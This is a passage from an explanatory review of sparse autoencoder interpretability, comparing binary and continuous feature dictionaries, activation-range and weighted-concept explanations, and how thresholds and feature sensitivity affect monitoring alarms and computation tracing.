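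On the larger model, the binary dictionary scored higher on every measure, but this result comes from a single training run. On the smaller model, where Quirke and colleagues ran training three times per setting, binary features matched or beat continuous ones when all features counted equally, but often did worse when features were weighted by frequency. The paper's abstract reports only the weighted result. The larger model's scores are a reason to repeat the experiment before ruling out binary features.

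Binary dictionaries raise the prediction loss more than continuous ones when they replace part of the model, and they contain more features that fire extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues found no meaning in the very frequent feature they examined. They suspect that such features absorb the information that weak activations hold in continuous dictionaries, which would mean that the uninterpretable activity has only moved to other features. They "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes".

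### A separate description for each range

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, leave the model's units as they are and assign each concept a range of strengths. They run labelled texts through the model, such as news articles sorted by topic, and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activation on each topic. The range for a topic is

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

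If the activations follow a normal distribution, this range contains nearly 99 per cent of them. For one neuron in Llama 3.2 3B, the texts near the mean were about computer chips. Texts near the upper boundary mixed technology with business, as in a story about Wi-Fi subscription plans. Those near the lower boundary tended to be about world news and sport.

To test the ranges, the researchers tried to make models fail on one topic while leaving the others intact. They selected the 30 to 50 per cent of neurons most active on the target topic, then set them to zero either everywhere or only when their activation fell within the topic's range. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

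| Model and categories | Target, whole neurons | Target, range only | Other categories, whole neurons | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Restricting the intervention to a range of activations damaged the target category almost as much as an unrestricted intervention did, and damaged the other categories less. On Llama, the other categories still lost 48 to 66 points, so the ranges overlapped considerably.

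The width of the ranges helps explain this. If two topics have the same standard deviation, their ranges overlap unless their means are more than five standard deviations apart. If the means are two standard deviations apart, each topic's range contains 69 per cent of the other's activations. A reader would need to know how common each topic is to judge which is more likely for an activation in the overlap.

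The method also reduced side effects on SAE features. Setting 81 features of a 16,000-feature dictionary to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 9.5, but doing so only within the target's activation range raised it by 1.0. In a dictionary of 65,000 features, the increase fell from 6.2 to 0.3. Haider and colleagues tested only interventions here, not whether describing a feature by activation range helps anyone understand it.

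The formula would also need changing for labels, because it suits activations that cluster around a mean, and many dictionary features have a long tail. For the exponential feature, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the range runs from −1.5 to 3.5 and includes 97 per cent of the firings, so it barely divides them. Percentiles of each concept's firings would work better.

Another limitation is that someone must choose the concepts and label the texts in advance. Haider and colleagues describe a method by Kopf and colleagues that doesn't require this. It clusters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and has a language model summarise each cluster, so it would still miss a meaning that appears only at weak activations.

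### A weighted sum of concepts

Separate descriptions can become unwieldy. Oikarinen and Weng point out that the earlier image method with five activation ranges produces 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways. Their own method, called linear explanations, uses one list of concepts with a weight for each:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability that the image contains the concept, taken from either human labels or a model that matches images with text. The method first fits the weights on images from the whole activation range, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short list by repeatedly adding whichever of ten promising concepts improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another would improve the prediction too little.

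This method showed that the channel responds to both snow and dog-like animals. Its explanation of the channel begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. Methods that looked only at the images with the strongest activations missed the dogs. Another channel responds to birds over most of its activation range, but the type of bird varies with activation strength.

A weighted list can attribute a weak activation either to a low-weight concept that is certainly present or to a high-weight concept that may be present. Suppose "dog" has a weight of 0.8 (an invented figure). A picture that certainly contains a dog then has a predicted activation of 0.8, and one with a 30 per cent chance of containing a snowmobile has a predicted activation of 0.83. The reader can't tell from the list which explanation applies to a given picture.

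Across all the channels in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, twice the 0.19 of the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 still accounts for only 14 per cent of the variance. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations with predicted ones, the explanations scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the average activation and 1 is perfect. The method takes about four seconds per neuron on one graphics processor, after an initial half-hour to process the images.

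Text has no equally convenient set of concepts, but a language model could propose some from a feature's activations in each band and estimate how strongly each concept is present. Some of the labels that Han and colleagues' agent wrote for SAE features, such as the one about "terrestrial" and "aquatic", are already close to this form. If such a label had numerical weights, an evaluator could test it against activations at every strength.

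### An alarm with 1,000 firings

An alarm's usefulness depends on how many real cases each threshold catches and how many false ones it lets through. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times in a month, and a reviewer finds that 90 of the 100 strong firings and 270 of the 900 weak ones are correct.

| Alarm sounds on | Alarms | Correct | Share correct | Correct firings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firing | 1,000 | 360 | 36% | 0% |
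| Strong firings only | 100 | 90 | 90% | 75% |

The threshold makes the alarm look far more reliable, but it discards three quarters of the correct firings, because weak firings are nine times as common as strong ones and a third as likely to be correct.

Reviewers have to read about 3.3 weak firings to find one real case, compared with 1.1 strong ones. Reading the weak firings is worthwhile if missing a case is worse than having to read 3.3 alarms. That is probably true for an alarm about biological weapons but not for one about spelling mistakes.

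The operator can also have a language model read the text around each weak firing before a person does. If the model keeps 90 per cent of the correct firings and 10 per cent of the incorrect ones, it passes on 243 correct and 63 incorrect. Adding the strong firings gives 406 alarms, 82 per cent of them correct, and the system loses only 27 of the 360 correct firings. This takes little compute because the language model reads 900 passages instead of the whole month's text.

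This arrangement requires recording weak activations. With an ordinary SAE, the operator can lower the threshold later. A gated or JumpReLU dictionary outputs zero below its learned threshold, so the operator would have to record the encoder's pre-threshold values.

### When the feature stays silent

The 360 correct firings may not include every real case, because the feature can stay at zero when its concept is present. No threshold can recover those cases. Quirke and colleagues found such misses even in a binary feature with perfect scores on both label tests. It fired on some but not all occurrences of "search" and related words. The tests didn't detect the misses because the passages where the feature didn't fire were chosen at random.

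*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* examines this problem on a larger scale. It defines a feature's sensitivity as how often the feature fires on texts that resemble its known examples. A language model read 15 of these examples and wrote ten similar texts. The model never saw a label, so a bad label couldn't lower the score. As a check, people rated 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate their feature. They judged 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from the known examples, close to the 83 per cent for texts that did activate the feature.

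Most features did well, but of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on the usual test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can fire in place of a general one, so that a "math" feature does not fire on algebra because an "algebra" feature does. An alarm for a broad concept should therefore also use the more specific features related to it.

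If the sensitivity is 0.86, the 360 correct firings in the alarm example imply about 419 real cases. An alarm that sounds on every firing would catch 86 per cent of them, while an alarm that sounds only on strong firings would catch about 21 per cent. If the sensitivity is 0.2, there would be 1,800 real cases, and the alarm for strong firings would catch 5 per cent.

These estimates are probably optimistic. Ten of the 15 examples were the feature's strongest, so the new texts mostly resembled its clearest cases. The researchers also excluded rare features and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79 per cent of the features in the largest dictionaries. They counted any activation above zero as a success, so sensitivity would be lower if activations had to exceed an alarm threshold.

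The study's results show no sign that learned thresholds lower sensitivity by suppressing more genuine activations. Ordinary SAEs without a learned threshold had the lowest sensitivity of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and were among the lowest on Pythia 160M, though the results were too noisy for a firm ranking.

### Reading, monitoring and tracing

When a feature's weak activations share a pattern, dashboard labels work best if they describe strong and weak activations separately. For example, "The Golden Gate Bridge; weakly, other landmarks" is short enough to display and much less misleading than "The Golden Gate Bridge" alone. If the weak activations share no pattern, the dashboard should hide the label below the strength at which it stops fitting, but still show that the feature is active. A weighted list suits readers who want to predict how strongly a feature activates, not just recognise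 its topic.

For monitoring, the operator should set a threshold using counts like those in the alarm example, and add a second check on weak firings if misses would be serious. The operator should also test the feature on new text containing the concept, including indirect and unusual cases. Binary features might eventually suit this task, since an alarm only needs a yes or no. For now they are a risky choice, because some fire very often and their label scores are mixed.

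Tracing a computation means following how features affect one another and the output, so activation strengths matter and small contributions can add up. Applying a threshold after training is a poor choice because it moves part of the computation into the unexplained error. For the exponential feature, a threshold of 1 would move 26 per cent of the total activation into the error. A gated or JumpReLU dictionary is better suited because the rest of the dictionary learns to work with the threshold and activation strengths aren't systematically underestimated.

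Someone tracing a computation should also include features with poor labels. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by label score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings, and ablated each group. Ablation raised the loss by a similar amount for nearly all the groups, and the only exceptions were two with very high label scores. A trace restricted to well-labelled features would therefore omit much of what affects the output.
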